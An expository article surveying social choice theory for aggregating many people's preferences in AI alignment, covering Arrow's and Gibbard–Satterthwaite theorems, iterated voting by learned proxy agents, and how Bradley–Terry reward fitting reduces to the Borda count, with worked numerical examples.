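# Alternatives to iterated voting for aggregating preferences in AI alignment

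## What has to be aggregated, and what the impossibility theorems rule out

Preference aggregation in AI alignment is the problem of turning many people's conflicting preferences into a single AI behaviour that serves all of them. One proposed solution is iterated voting, in which voters see the current result and may change their votes, round after round, until nobody wants to. Each person's votes would be cast by a proxy agent, a program trained to act on that person's preferences in a collective decision. Other researchers have proposed scoring answers with a function fitted to everyone's judgments, drawing the answer by lottery, bargaining, using payments or budgets of votes, choosing a set of statements that represents the group, or letting people deliberate first.

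All of these proposals draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Its best-known results are impossibility theorems, proofs that no rule can have certain attractive properties together.

### Why one assistant needs a rule

Giving each user a personal version of the assistant avoids the problem well enough for the tone or length of answers. But people also care about what an assistant tells others, and someone who would never ask for bomb-building instructions may not want anyone else to get them either. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, calls such preferences "nosy" and treats them as ubiquitous in content moderation and alignment.

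Other choices are made only once, for everybody. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) goes through these choices at each stage of developing a machine-learning system: whether to build it, which data to collect, how to settle conflicting labels, and which architecture and training objective to use. The people affected may disagree at every stage. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues argue that a few decision-makers usually make these choices centrally, so any aggregation of preferences happens implicitly or not at all.

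Much of the technical work concerns one stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe from a voting theorist's side. Developers show human annotators a prompt with two candidate answers and record which answer each annotator prefers. They then fit a reward model, a function that scores the system's outputs, so that its scores predict the recorded choices. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers answer y to answer y′ depends only on the gap between their scores r:

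P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Finally, the developers train the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose outputs (usually a probability distribution over them). Training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A larger parameter β makes the penalty weaker. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(β·r), where r is the answer's score.

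Suppose 55 annotators in 100 prefer one answer and 45 prefer the other. The formula gives the same fitted gap in scores, ln(55/45) or about 0.20, whether the public is divided or consists of a hundred identical people who each find the choice nearly a toss-up. If the policy initially gives the two answers equally often, then after training with β at 20 it gives the majority's answer about 98 times in 100. Halpern and colleagues warn that an aggregation error that looks minor in the reward model can grow large in the policy in this way.

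### One profile, three winners

A preference profile is the list of everyone's preferences over the same options. Ordinal preferences are rankings, while cardinal preferences are numbers that also measure how strongly a person prefers each option.

Suppose a hundred people must choose how an assistant answers a contested question. Answer A gives one side's verdict, answer B gives the other side's, and answer C sets out both.

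| | People | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-supporters | 45 | 4 | 0 | 1 | A, C, B |
| B-supporters | 35 | 0 | 10 | 2 | B, C, A |
| C-supporters | 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 | C, B, A |
| Total value | 100 | 180 | 450 | 235 | |

Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, A wins with 45 against 35 for B and 20 for C. In head-to-head majority votes, C beats A by 55 to 45 and B by 65 to 35, which makes C the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head-to-head. A also loses to B, 55 to 45, so the plurality winner loses both of its head-to-head votes. B has the highest total value, 450, because its supporters care much more than anyone else does.

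Adding values assumes that one person's 4 means the same as another person's 4. Multiplying all the A-supporters' numbers by three changes neither anyone's ranking of the options nor the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but A now wins with 540 against 450 for B and 325 for C. Whether the A-supporters' scale "really" runs to 4 or to 12 depends on how their minds compare with other people's. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought this question had no answer because "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to the neoclassical economics of his day.

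Voting rules can also disagree when they use only rankings, without cardinal values. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) constructed a profile of 23 rankings over three options in which three established rules each put a different option first. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head majorities and, if they form a cycle, discards the narrowest. The position paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, when, as they noted, few people had connected social choice with the alignment of modern AI systems. They asked AI developers which humans judge the outputs, by what criteria, and how those judgments are combined. Two years later,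 Halpern and colleagues surveyed the results that had accumulated.

### The axioms

Theorists compare rules by axioms, which are properties that a rule must have on every preference profile. Few people object to two of these, unanimity and anonymity. *Unanimity* requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks that option higher. *Anonymity* requires that the result stay the same when people swap preferences. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that engineers can build this symmetry directly into a neural network that learns an aggregation rule.

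*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) is more contentious. It requires that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. Plurality violates it. If the twenty C-supporters move B above C in their rankings, A's 45 to 35 lead over B becomes a 55 to 45 lead for B, even though those voters preferred B to A all along.

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Plurality is not strategyproof. Suppose ties go to A, and ten of the C-supporters have already switched to B, so that A and B have 45 votes each. If one more C-supporter falsely puts B first, the winner changes from A, which she values at 0, to B, which she values at 5.

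*Condorcet consistency* means that the rule picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In the example, the Condorcet winner is C, but plurality and total value both pick another option.

*Clone robustness* means that adding a clone, a copy or near-copy of an existing option, should make no real difference to the result. If the example included a second wording of A, and A's supporters split 23 to 22 between the two wordings, B would lead on first choices with 35. Halpern and colleagues consider this weakness especially natural in language models, which produce the same answer in many paraphrases. The number of paraphrases among the candidates depends partly on chance in sampling and gives a developer little information about what people want.

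*Proportionality* means that a group with 35 per cent of the people controls roughly 35 per cent of the outcome. It applies only when the outcome can be divided, as a set of statements, a series of decisions or a probability can, and not when there is a single winning answer.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Arrow asked which rules can turn people's rankings into one collective ranking, whatever those rankings happen to be. His theorem, in the modern form found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), takes a finite number of people and more than two options. People may rank options as tied. No rule then satisfies all five of these conditions:

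- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto, which is unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the result follows on every profile.
- IIA: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on the individual rankings of x and y.

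Familiar voting rules violate different conditions. The Borda count violates IIA. Head-to-head majority voting satisfies IIA but can produce a cycle. For example, if three people rank three options as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. With only two options, no cycle can arise, and majority voting meets every condition.

The hundred people in the running example produce no cycle. Majorities rank C above B and B above A. This is because the three answers lie on a line, with C between A and B, and everybody likes an answer less the further it lies from their favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences always give a majority ranking with the middle voter's favourite on top. The result also holds for these hundred people, because the fiftieth and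 fifty-first from A's end of the line both favour C. A developer who could count on single-peaked preferences could drop the condition of unrestricted domain, and Arrow's theorem would no longer apply. But contested questions do not always fit on one line.

IIA has drawn the most criticism. The political theorist Gerry Mackie pointed out that it excludes information most people would call relevant. In the 2000 American presidential election, for example, the public's ranking of Gore and Bush could not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. Conitzer and colleagues concluded that anyone working with rankings should weaken IIA to avoid dictators and small groups with vetoes.

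William Riker concluded from the theorem in 1982 that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice theory, most theorists in the field have since moved beyond such readings. The theorem is a worst-case result, meaning that every rule violates at least one condition on some profile or pair of profiles. It does not establish how often such profiles occur, and An and Du count this failure to account for real data among the main limits of the axiomatic method.

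### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

An assistant needs only one answer, not a ranking of all possible answers. But even when a rule picks only a winner, people may have reason to misreport their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the central result in the 1970s, and *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a compact version. Suppose there are finitely many options, at least three, and each person ranks them without ties. The rule picks exactly one option for every possible profile of rankings. It is strategyproof if no one can ever get an option they prefer by misreporting their ranking. If the rule is strategyproof and each option wins on at least one profile, then the rule is dictatorial, meaning that the same person's top-ranked option always wins.

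Reny's proof makes it fairly easy to see where the dictator comes from. A strategyproof rule under which every option can win must be monotonic, meaning that a winner keeps winning as long as no one moves another option above it. Reny starts with a profile in which everyone ranks option a first and option b last, so a wins. He then raises b one place at a time in one person's ranking, then in the next person's, until b tops every ranking and has to win. The outcome must flip from a to b at some point, and monotonicity permits this only when b overtakes a in someone's ranking. By rearranging the other rankings around a third option, Reny shows that a wins whenever this pivotal person ranks it first, whatever everyone else reports. Since a could have been any option, every option has a dictator, and it must be the same person each time because two people cannot dictate different options at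 once. Nearly the same steps prove Arrow's theorem, with IIA in place of monotonicity.

How much this matters in practice depends on what the voters know. The C-supporter who switched to B needed to know that A and B were tied. An annotator who labels isolated pairs of answers seldom has that kind of information, although *Aggregation* warns that annotators may answer strategically if they think it will bring them a better result. Proxy agents in iterated voting see the current result in every round, which is the information a manipulator wants.

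### What each family of mechanisms gives up

Both theorems still apply to iterated voting. It uses ordinary voting rules, which voters can manipulate, and lets them keep changing their votes until no one makes another change. Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because under ideal conditions it ranks answers as the Borda count would.

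Voting rules that use lotteries do not have to pick a single definite winner. This is a small step for a language model, whose policy is already a probability distribution. Conitzer and colleagues suggested that fairness may even be a reason not to always give the same answer to a controversial question. However, *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) showed that only a narrow class of these rules is strategyproof.

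Bargaining and welfare functions use numerical preferences rather than only rankings. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds for cardinal preferences unless they can be compared between people. Some bargaining rules don't need this comparison, but they do need a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Grading is a more modest alternative. If everyone grades each option on a shared scale and the option with the highest median grade wins, the rule satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. If the values in the running example are read as grades, the medians are 0 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C, so B wins, and it still wins if the A-supporters triple the numbers they give. But the method requires people to mean roughly the same thing by the same grade. If they don't, a closely related impossibility applies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia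 of Philosophy explains.

Richer ballots also leave voters with an incentive to lie. Under total value, A's supporters could get A by falsely tripling the values they report. Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers ballots of any form, including scores.

Payments avoid that theorem by changing what people have preferences about. Once each outcome includes a charge, everyone prefers a smaller charge to a larger one, so some rankings of the outcomes can no longer occur, and the proof requires that every ranking be possible. Vote budgets use an artificial currency and also drop the assumption that the group decides one question at a time. An A-supporter, who values A at only 4, might save her votes for a question that matters more to her.

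Choosing a set of statements also gives up the single winner, since several answers can be chosen together. It gives up the fixed list of options too if someone, or a language model, writes new statements during the process. Deliberation goes further and lets both the options and the preferences change before anyone chooses. In the running example, B beats A by 55 to 45 when they are the only options, and C can win only after someone has proposed it.

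## Iterated voting by learned proxies

The proposal to align an AI system with many people through iterated voting dates from 2020. Its author separated two problems, learning what each person wants and combining the results, and wanted to use machine learning for both. The procedure has four steps:

1. Infer each person's preferences from what they do and from what they approve of.
2. Train a proxy agent for each person on those preferences.
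3. Let the proxies vote over and over, showing them the result of each round before the next.
4. Stop when a clear winner has settled.

The first step uses both actions and stated approval because behaviour alone cannot separate a preference from a bias. Someone who never saves for retirement may care little about old age, or may care a great deal and be bad at acting on it. People discount the future more steeply in their actions than in what they say they approve of. A real preference should show up in both sources, so a gap between them suggests a bias. The method misses any bias that affects both sources equally, and someone must still supply assumptions about what counts as a bias. The author suggested first testing whether models fitted to actions differ at all from those fitted to approval.

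The author's argument for voting began with a study of kidney exchange, in which researchers had fitted a Bradley–Terry model to people's judgments about pairs of patients. The author argued that such a simple statistical method could not combine numerical preferences over a continuous range of actions. A single vote has a different problem, because it is subject to the impossibility theorems. The author accepted those theorems and proposed letting the proxies vote strategically, hoping that this would lead to a stable outcome. Repeating the vote was also meant to make the result depend less on the voting rule, whereas the designer of a moral parliament defends one particular rule in advance. The author had fairly modest uses in mind, such as an AI system that governs a hospital's operations.

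### Agents that learn from the winner alone

The author's evidence was an experiment with very simple learning agents, which the proposal called a proof of concept. The main work of this kind is *Learning Agents for Iterative Voting* by Airiau, Grandi and Perotto (2017). In the workshop version (*Proceedings of ALA 2016*), each agent has a private ranking of the candidates. All agents vote at the same time under plurality, and then each learns only who won.

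An agent keeps an estimate Q(c) of how well it does by voting for candidate c. After a vote for c, it updates the estimate with the value r that it places on the winner:

Q(c) ← 0.1·r + 0.9·Q(c)

In the simplest variant, the agent always votes for the candidate with the highest estimate, and every estimate starts at the maximum, say 1. Suppose the agent's favourite keeps losing to a candidate worth 0.5 to it. After one round, the estimate for the favourite falls to 0.95 while the others are still at 1, so the agent votes for another candidate next. Over many rounds, agents whose favourites have no chance gradually shift their votes towards candidates who can win.

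*Interaction and Expressivity in Collective Decision-Making* (Grandi, 2022) gives results for 9 voters and 7 candidates, averaged over 7,331 profiles that had a Condorcet winner. The rankings were mildly correlated, so some voters tended to share the same ranking. After about 300 rounds, the agents elected the Condorcet winner in roughly 85 per cent of cases, more often than the standard forms of iterated voting and many classical one-shot rules did.

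That is a good result for agents that know only the last winner, but some one-shot rules do better when given full rankings. The Copeland rule, which scores each option by its head-to-head wins minus its losses, elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. A developer who has trained a proxy for each person already has everyone's preferences and could apply Copeland directly, without 300 rounds of voting. Learning from so little information is more useful when people vote for themselves and would rather not reveal a full ranking.

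Liekah's *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting*, a master's thesis that Grandi supervised in 2019, is a follow-up that covers votes on several yes-or-no questions at once. It starts from a known paradox. Three voters face three proposals. Each voter wants a different pair to pass and regards passing all three as the worst outcome. Every proposal has two supporters, so majority voting passes all three.

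Liekah let agents vote on such questions for 2,000 rounds and averaged the results over 500 games per setting. Three agents learned to reach outcomes they ranked higher on average if they sometimes experimented, while agents that always took the best-looking option got stuck. Fifteen agents learned more slowly, and they hardly improved when the reward halved with each step down the ranking. The rankings were of the same kind and only their conversion into numbers differed, so a developer's choice of reward scale can determine whether the proxies find a compromise.

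In *Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple referenda*, Grandi, Lang and colleagues studied people voting in a laboratory on two linked yes-or-no issues and found that iterated voting may improve the outcome for the group.

### Voting one at a time

Most of the theory assumes simpler voters than learned proxies. In the standard model, which Meir (2017) surveys in *Iterative Voting*, every voter has a fixed ranking without ties and starts by voting for her favourite. Voters then see the totals and may change their votes one at a time. Each makes a best reply, which means she assumes the other votes will stay the same and picks the vote that gives her the best winner. The process ends at a Nash equilibrium, where no voter can get a better winner by changing only her own vote.

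Stability alone is a weak reason to favor an outcome. If ten people all vote for an option they all hate, the result is an equilibrium because no one can change the winner by switching their vote. Starting from truthful votes is meant to avoid such outcomes.

In the running example, the truthful totals are 45 for A, 35 for B and 20 for C. If each of the hundred people has a separate proxy, one changed vote can raise B to at most 36. No single proxy can change the winner, so none changes its vote, and A wins, as it would in a single plurality vote.

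In closer contests voters do change their votes, but under plurality they eventually stop. Meir and three co-authors proved this in 2010, assuming that a fixed order breaks ties and that every voter who switches chooses the option that wins as a result (a "direct reply"). The proof is simplest when voters start with truthful votes and make best replies. An option is a potential winner if one more vote would put it in front.

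- A voter never abandons the current winner, because if she is voting for it, she already prefers it to every other potential winner.
- Each move therefore takes a vote from a losing option and gives it to the new winner, so the winning score never falls.
- An option that has dropped out of the potential winners can never catch up again.
- A voter who moves thus always moves down her own ranking, which she can do at most m − 1 times if there are m options.

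With n voters, the process ends after at most n(m − 1) moves. For a hundred people and three options, that is 200.

Without the restriction to direct replies, even three voters can cycle forever. Suppose ties go to X and one voter always votes for X. Ann ranks the options X, Y, Z and Ben ranks them Z, Y, X. At the start Ann votes for Y and Ben for Z, so X wins the three-way tie. Ben switches to Y, which wins with two votes. Ann switches to Z, her least favourite, because this restores the tie and X wins. Ben then switches to Z, which wins. Ann returns to Y, so X wins again and all the votes are back where they started.

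Veto, in which each voter rejects one option and the option with the fewest rejections wins, also settles under direct replies. Most other common rules lack this guarantee. Meir lists examples of endless cycles for the Borda count and for rules under which each voter approves a fixed number of two or more options. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (Kavner and Xia, 2021) adds several rules based on head-to-head comparisons to the list of those that can cycle. Plurality can also cycle if some votes weigh more than others or if voters move simultaneously.

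These cycles are rare in practice, and Meir reports that simulations almost always settle quickly. *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting* (Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues, 2013) proves that several other rules settle if voters may make only certain simple changes to their ballots. In the paper's experiments, most rules elected the Condorcet winner more often with this restricted iteration than without iteration. A designer who wants a guarantee that voting will settle still has to choose the voting rule and the permitted moves together.

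### Three proxies instead of a hundred

Suppose each group in the example has one proxy, which casts the group's votes as a bloc. The three proxies have 45, 35 and 20 votes, and two of them can change the winner.

If the C-supporters' proxy moves first, it switches to B, because its group values B at 5 and A at 0. B now has 55 votes and wins, since no proxy can get a better result by changing only its own vote. If the B-supporters' proxy moves first, it switches to C, which its group values at 2, more than A. C now has 55 votes and wins. The same preferences and voting rule thus produce two stable results, with a total value of 450 for B and 235 for C.

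Each group would rather have the other group's proxy move. The B-supporters get 10 if the C-supporters' proxy moves and only 2 if their own does. The difference is smaller for the C-supporters, who get 6 if the B-supporters' proxy moves and 5 if their own does. Whoever sets the order of moves therefore chooses the winner.

The number of proxies per group matters as well. In the table below, ties go to A.

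| Proxies | Order of moves | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| One per group | C-supporters' proxy first | B |
| One per group | B-supporters' proxy first | C |
| One per group | All at once, every round | A, every round |
| C-supporters split into 10 and 10 | Any, one at a time | C |
| B-supporters split into 18 and 17 | Any, one at a time | B |
| Both groups split | Any, one at a time | A |

When all proxies move at once, the B-supporters' proxy switches to C just as the C-supporters' proxy switches to B, so A still leads with 45 votes. In the next round both switch back, and the cycle repeats forever.

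Splitting works because no proxy in a split group can change the winner by switching alone. If half of the C-supporters switch to B, B reaches only 45, which ties with A, and A wins the tie. Their proxies therefore don't switch, and the B-supporters' proxy has to switch instead. The B-supporters can split too. If both groups split, no single proxy can change the result, and A wins, which is the worst outcome for both groups.

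Even when nobody is trying to manipulate the vote, the developer must decide whether to give each person a proxy or group similar people together, and in what order the proxies may move. Each decision can change which answer the assistant gives, even though neither looks like a decision about values.

### Possible and necessary winners

*On Iterative Voting Outcomes in Plurality Elections* (Mousseau, Surugue and colleagues, 2025) studies how often the order of moves affects the outcome in ordinary plurality, where each voter has one vote. It calls an option a possible iterative winner if it wins under at least one order of moves, and a necessary iterative winner if it wins under every order. In one of its examples, which has three voters and the same structure as the three bloc proxies, two options are possible winners and neither is a necessary winner.

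With three options, there are at most two possible winners. Mousseau and colleagues show that with four or more, there are elections in which every option can win under some order, though such elections seem to be very rare. The researchers drew 1,000 random elections for each combination of three to five options and several electorate sizes from 5 to 15 voters, leaving out elections in which nobody wanted to move. The average number of possible winners stayed below 1.6. Most of these elections had one possible winner, and about a fifth had two.

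A computer can quickly check whether an option is a necessary winner, even in a large election. Deciding whether an option is a possible winner is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A developer could therefore find out fairly easily whether the order of moves affects the outcome, but might struggle to list all the possible winners if it does.

If a Condorcet winner is a potential winner at the start, some order of moves elects it. In the running example with a hundred voters, C starts 25 votes behind A and has no chance. Mousseau and colleagues also proved that, averaged over all orders, iteration makes plurality more likely to elect the Condorcet winner when rankings are random and voters greatly outnumber options. But according to Meir, simulations show that iteration makes rules that already elect Condorcet winners slightly worse at doing so.

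In large electorates, iteration usually changes nothing. Suppose every way of dividing first choices among m options is equally likely. Mousseau and colleagues show that the chance that nobody wants to move is then at least

n(n − 1) / ((n + m − 1)(n + m − 2))

For three options, the bound is 68 per cent with 10 voters, 82 per cent with 20 and 96 per cent with 100. If instead each voter draws a ranking independently and at random, close results are more common and the bound rises much more slowly, passing 50 per cent only at 137 voters. In both cases it approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows, so an assistant with millions of users, each with a separate proxy, would almost always end up with the ordinary plurality winner.

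Uncertainty about the totals can lead voters in a large electorate to start changing their votes again. In Meir's model, each voter allows for some error in the totals and treats every option that could win within that margin as a contender. Voters change their votes only if the change might help them and cannot hurt them.

In the running example, suppose all hundred voters allow for an error of 8 votes in each option's total. B could then have as many as 43 votes and A as few as 37, but C could have at most 28. The C-supporters conclude that C cannot win and move to B, which wins by 55 to 45. With a margin of 2 votes, only A seems able to win and nobody moves. With a margin of 15, all three options seem able to win, so everyone sticks with their favourite and A wins again. In simulations that Meir summarises, strategic voting likewise first increases with uncertainty and then declines, and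 outcomes are best near the peak. However, proxies have no natural level of uncertainty, so the developer would have to choose one, and in this example that choice determines whether A or B wins.

### What iteration does to welfare

Theorists measure the effect on welfare by comparing the truthful winner with the worst result that iteration can reach. For a profile P, let w₀ be the truthful plurality winner, let E(P) be the set of options that can win at an equilibrium reached from truthful votes, and let W(x) be the sum of everyone's value for option x. The loss is

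D(P) = W(w₀) − the smallest W(x) for any x in E(P)

The additive dynamic price of anarchy is the largest loss over all profiles with n voters. With the three bloc proxies, the truthful winner, A, has a total value of 180, and the worse of the two stable results, C, has 235. The loss is therefore 180 − 235 = −55, which is a gain of 55.

Brânzei and colleagues introduced the measure in 2013 and found that it is 1 for plurality. But they measured welfare by plurality scores, so a person gains one point if her favourite wins and nothing otherwise. Their result therefore means that the final winner has at most one fewer first-choice supporter than the truthful winner. It doesn't account for how everyone else feels about the change.

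Kavner and Xia asked what happens when second and third choices have value too. They let each voter receive a fixed value for her first choice, a lower one for her second, and so on, on the same scale for everybody. The worst-case loss then grows in proportion to the number of voters. With 98 voters and three options, their construction looks like this:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 33 | X, Z, Y |
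| 33 | Y, X, Z |
| 15 | Z, X, Y |
| 17 | Z, Y, X |

X and Y have 33 first choices each, Z has 32, and X wins the tie. The Z-supporters then take turns abandoning Z, some for Y and some for X. More of them prefer Y, so Y wins. If a first choice is worth two points and a second choice one, the winner's total falls from 114 for X to 83 for Y. It falls because the Y-supporters rank X second, while the X-supporters rank Y last. The Z-supporters decide the outcome without regard to either group's preferences.

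Kavner and Xia proved a more encouraging result for the average case. If every ranking is equally likely for every voter, iteration raises expected welfare by at least a constant amount, whatever the order of moves. The gain comes mainly from elections in which two options are nearly tied. Supporters of the other options then choose between the two, and the one that more voters prefer wins. Under truthful plurality, a single vote or the tie-breaking rule would have decided between them.

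Kavner and Xia later found that this result depends on assuming uniformly random preferences, which real preferences are not. In *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024), they studied voters who each draw one of four rankings. X > Y > Z and Y > Z > X each have probability p, between one third and one half, and the remaining probability is split equally between Z > Y > X and Z > X > Y. For large even numbers of voters, iteration raises expected welfare if p is below 0.4 and lowers it if p is above 0.4. At 0.4, the effect shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. For large odd numbers of voters, iteration raises expected welfare for every p in the range.

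When Z-supporters make up less than a fifth of an electorate with an even number of voters, strategic voting lowers welfare on average, but adding one voter turns the harm into a benefit. In these cases the expected change in total welfare stays roughly constant as the electorate grows, so the change per person goes to zero. There is little support for the view that strategic voting either ruins or improves the outcome in large electorates. Kavner and Xia add that experiments with simulated and human voters have been inconclusive about welfare.

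The worst case deserves more attention than the averages when one party controls the process. Kavner and Xia give the example of a website where a virtual assistant advises users when to change their votes. A developer who schedules proxies has the same control over timing. The price of anarchy limits how much damage either could do through timing alone.

### Faithful proxies and strategic training

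In the learning experiments, the researchers gave every agent its ranking. A proxy for a real person, including one built on a language model, would have to infer the ranking, and the proposal's author acknowledged that the usual problems of learning one person's preferences remain unsolved. Iterated voting also requires the proxy to infer more than the person's favourite, which is all a plurality ballot needs, because a proxy that votes strategically has to know what the person would settle for.

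In the bloc example, suppose the C-supporters' proxy gets their favourite right but wrongly ranks A above B. It then never switches to B, so the B-supporters' proxy moves instead, and C wins whichever proxy has the first turn. With a hundred separate proxies, a few errors about favourites can decide the winner. If six A-supporters' proxies wrongly favour B, then B leads by 41 to 39 and wins. Random mistakes partly cancel out in a large population, but a mistake that all the proxies share, perhaps because they are copies of the same model, does not.

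It is also unclear what a faithful proxy should do. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) compared reinforcement-learning voters with the people who had voted on public projects in Aarau and Toulouse. The trained agents achieved higher and more evenly spread satisfaction than the real voters, but gave a larger share of their votes to cheap projects. They did well if a proxy should get its person more of what they want, but not if it should vote as the person would. Judging the agents by satisfaction scores alone works only if the scores capture everything the voters cared about, and a resident may have had good reasons to back one expensive project over several cheap ones.

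Proxies trained for results are likely to learn strategy without being told to. In the 2026 paper *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki used deep reinforcement learning to train voters for elections that choose several winners at once, and the agents learned to manipulate the elections. The proposal relies on this behaviour, but the people behind the proxies can be strategic too, which is a problem.

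From a person's point of view, the whole procedure is a single voting rule that takes everyone's actions and approvals and returns a winner. The proxies' rounds of voting, however many there are, are part of the counting. If the order of moves is fixed and the proxies do not act at random, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the complete procedure, so with three or more possible winners and no dictator, someone can sometimes gain by training her proxy on false preferences.

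In the bloc example, suppose the B-supporters' proxy always moves first, so that C wins when all the proxies are accurate. The B-supporters could train their proxy to rank A above C. It would then not switch to C, the C-supporters' proxy would switch to B, and the B-supporters would get 10 instead of 2. If the C-supporters' proxy moved first, the C-supporters could train it to rank A above B and get 6 instead of 5.

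Lying to a proxy is harder than lying on a ballot. The liars need to know roughly what the other groups want and who moves when, and they have to mislead a system that also learns from their behaviour. False approvals are easy to give, but false behaviour may be hard to keep up. If people fake only their approvals, these will conflict with their behaviour, and the inference step may discard either one, depending on its assumptions about bias. Groups that succeed may still regret it. If the B-supporters and the C-supporters both mislead their proxies into preferring A to a compromise, neither proxy changes its vote, and A wins.

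## Fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons

Developers usually fit a single Bradley–Terry reward to everyone's comparisons rather than using proxies or repeated votes. The iterated-voting proposal describes this method as too simple for the job. With enough data, the fit ranks answers as the Borda count would, so these developers are already applying a voting rule, whether or not they chose the method for that reason.

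### How the fit works

In the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier, the chance that an annotator prefers answer y to answer z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). Each answer y has a single score r(y), so the model treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared opinion. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted scores as the preferences of a "mythical" user who stands in for everyone.

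To find the scores, the developer minimises a loss. Each comparison in which an annotator preferred y to z adds this amount:

ln(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

A comparison adds 0.69 to the total loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer's score is 2 higher, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. The scores that minimize the total loss also make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose all 100 people in the running example compare every pair of answers. The best fit gives A and B equal scores and puts C 0.41 higher. The model predicts that 60 people prefer C to A and 60 prefer C to B, but the actual numbers are 55 and 65. No scores can match all the percentages. B and C each beat A by 55 to 45, so they would need equal scores, but 65 people prefer C to B.

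### Why the fit agrees with the Borda count

The fit gets each answer's average win rate right, even though it gets individual percentages wrong. C's predicted win rates of 60 and 60 have the same average as its real ones, 55 and 65. Halpern and colleagues' proof builds on this. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. Suppose also that comparing an answer with itself counts as a tie, so that every answer faces the same opponents.

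1. If the developer raises r(y) slightly, each opponent z changes the loss at a rate proportional to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y preferred to z), which is the predicted win rate minus the real one.
2. At the minimum these differences average out to zero, so y's average predicted win rate equals its average real win rate.
3. The average real win rate is y's Borda score on a different scale, since the Borda count gives an answer one point each time a person ranks it above another answer.
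4. An answer with score t has an average predicted win rate equal to the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all opponents. This rises with t, so the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher fitted score.

In the example, the Borda scores are 90 for A, 90 for B and 120 for C. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to a 1929 paper on tournament results by Ernst Zermelo. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, gives the same result under these conditions. *Aggregation* says that DPO raises each answer's probability in proportion to its Borda score, but the proof shows only that the increases follow the same order as the scores. For instance, C's Borda score is only a third higher than A's, but if the policy starts by giving them equally often, after training with β set to 20 it gives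 C about 3,300 times as often as A.

The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable. Only 20 people rank C first, but nobody ranks it last. Such an answer can beat one that a majority ranks first. If 55 people rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 45 rank them Y, Z, X, then Y beats X by 145 points to 110. This suits a developer who wants to avoid answers that a large minority hates. Critics object that the method gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

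Many developers take a majority vote on each pair first and fit the model to the majority's choices, treating the minority's labels as errors. The fitted reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. If the majorities form no cycle, the best-fitting scores grow without limit, so the developer must penalise large scores. In the running example, C has two wins, B one and A none. A falls from a tie for second place to last, although 45 people rank it first. In the X, Y, Z example, X now wins. Under this method, a majority of 51 to 49 counts as much as one of 99 to 1. The majority vote makes no difference if only one annotator judges each pair.

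### Near-copies can change the winner

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers are in the comparison set. For example, adding B′, a clone of B with slightly worse wording that everyone ranks just below B, can raise B's score.

| | Score without B′ | Score with B′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 135 |
| B | 90 | 190 |
| C | 120 | 185 |
| B′ | – | 90 |

B gains 100 points because everyone prefers it to B′, while C gains only 65 because B's supporters rank B′ above C. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

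Suppose the starting policy gives all the answers equally often and β is 20. Without B′ in the data, the trained policy gives C more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Adding B′ makes it give B about 75 per cent of the time and C about 25 per cent. C's supporters could respond by adding a slightly worse copy of C, which would put C back in the lead by 285 to 225.

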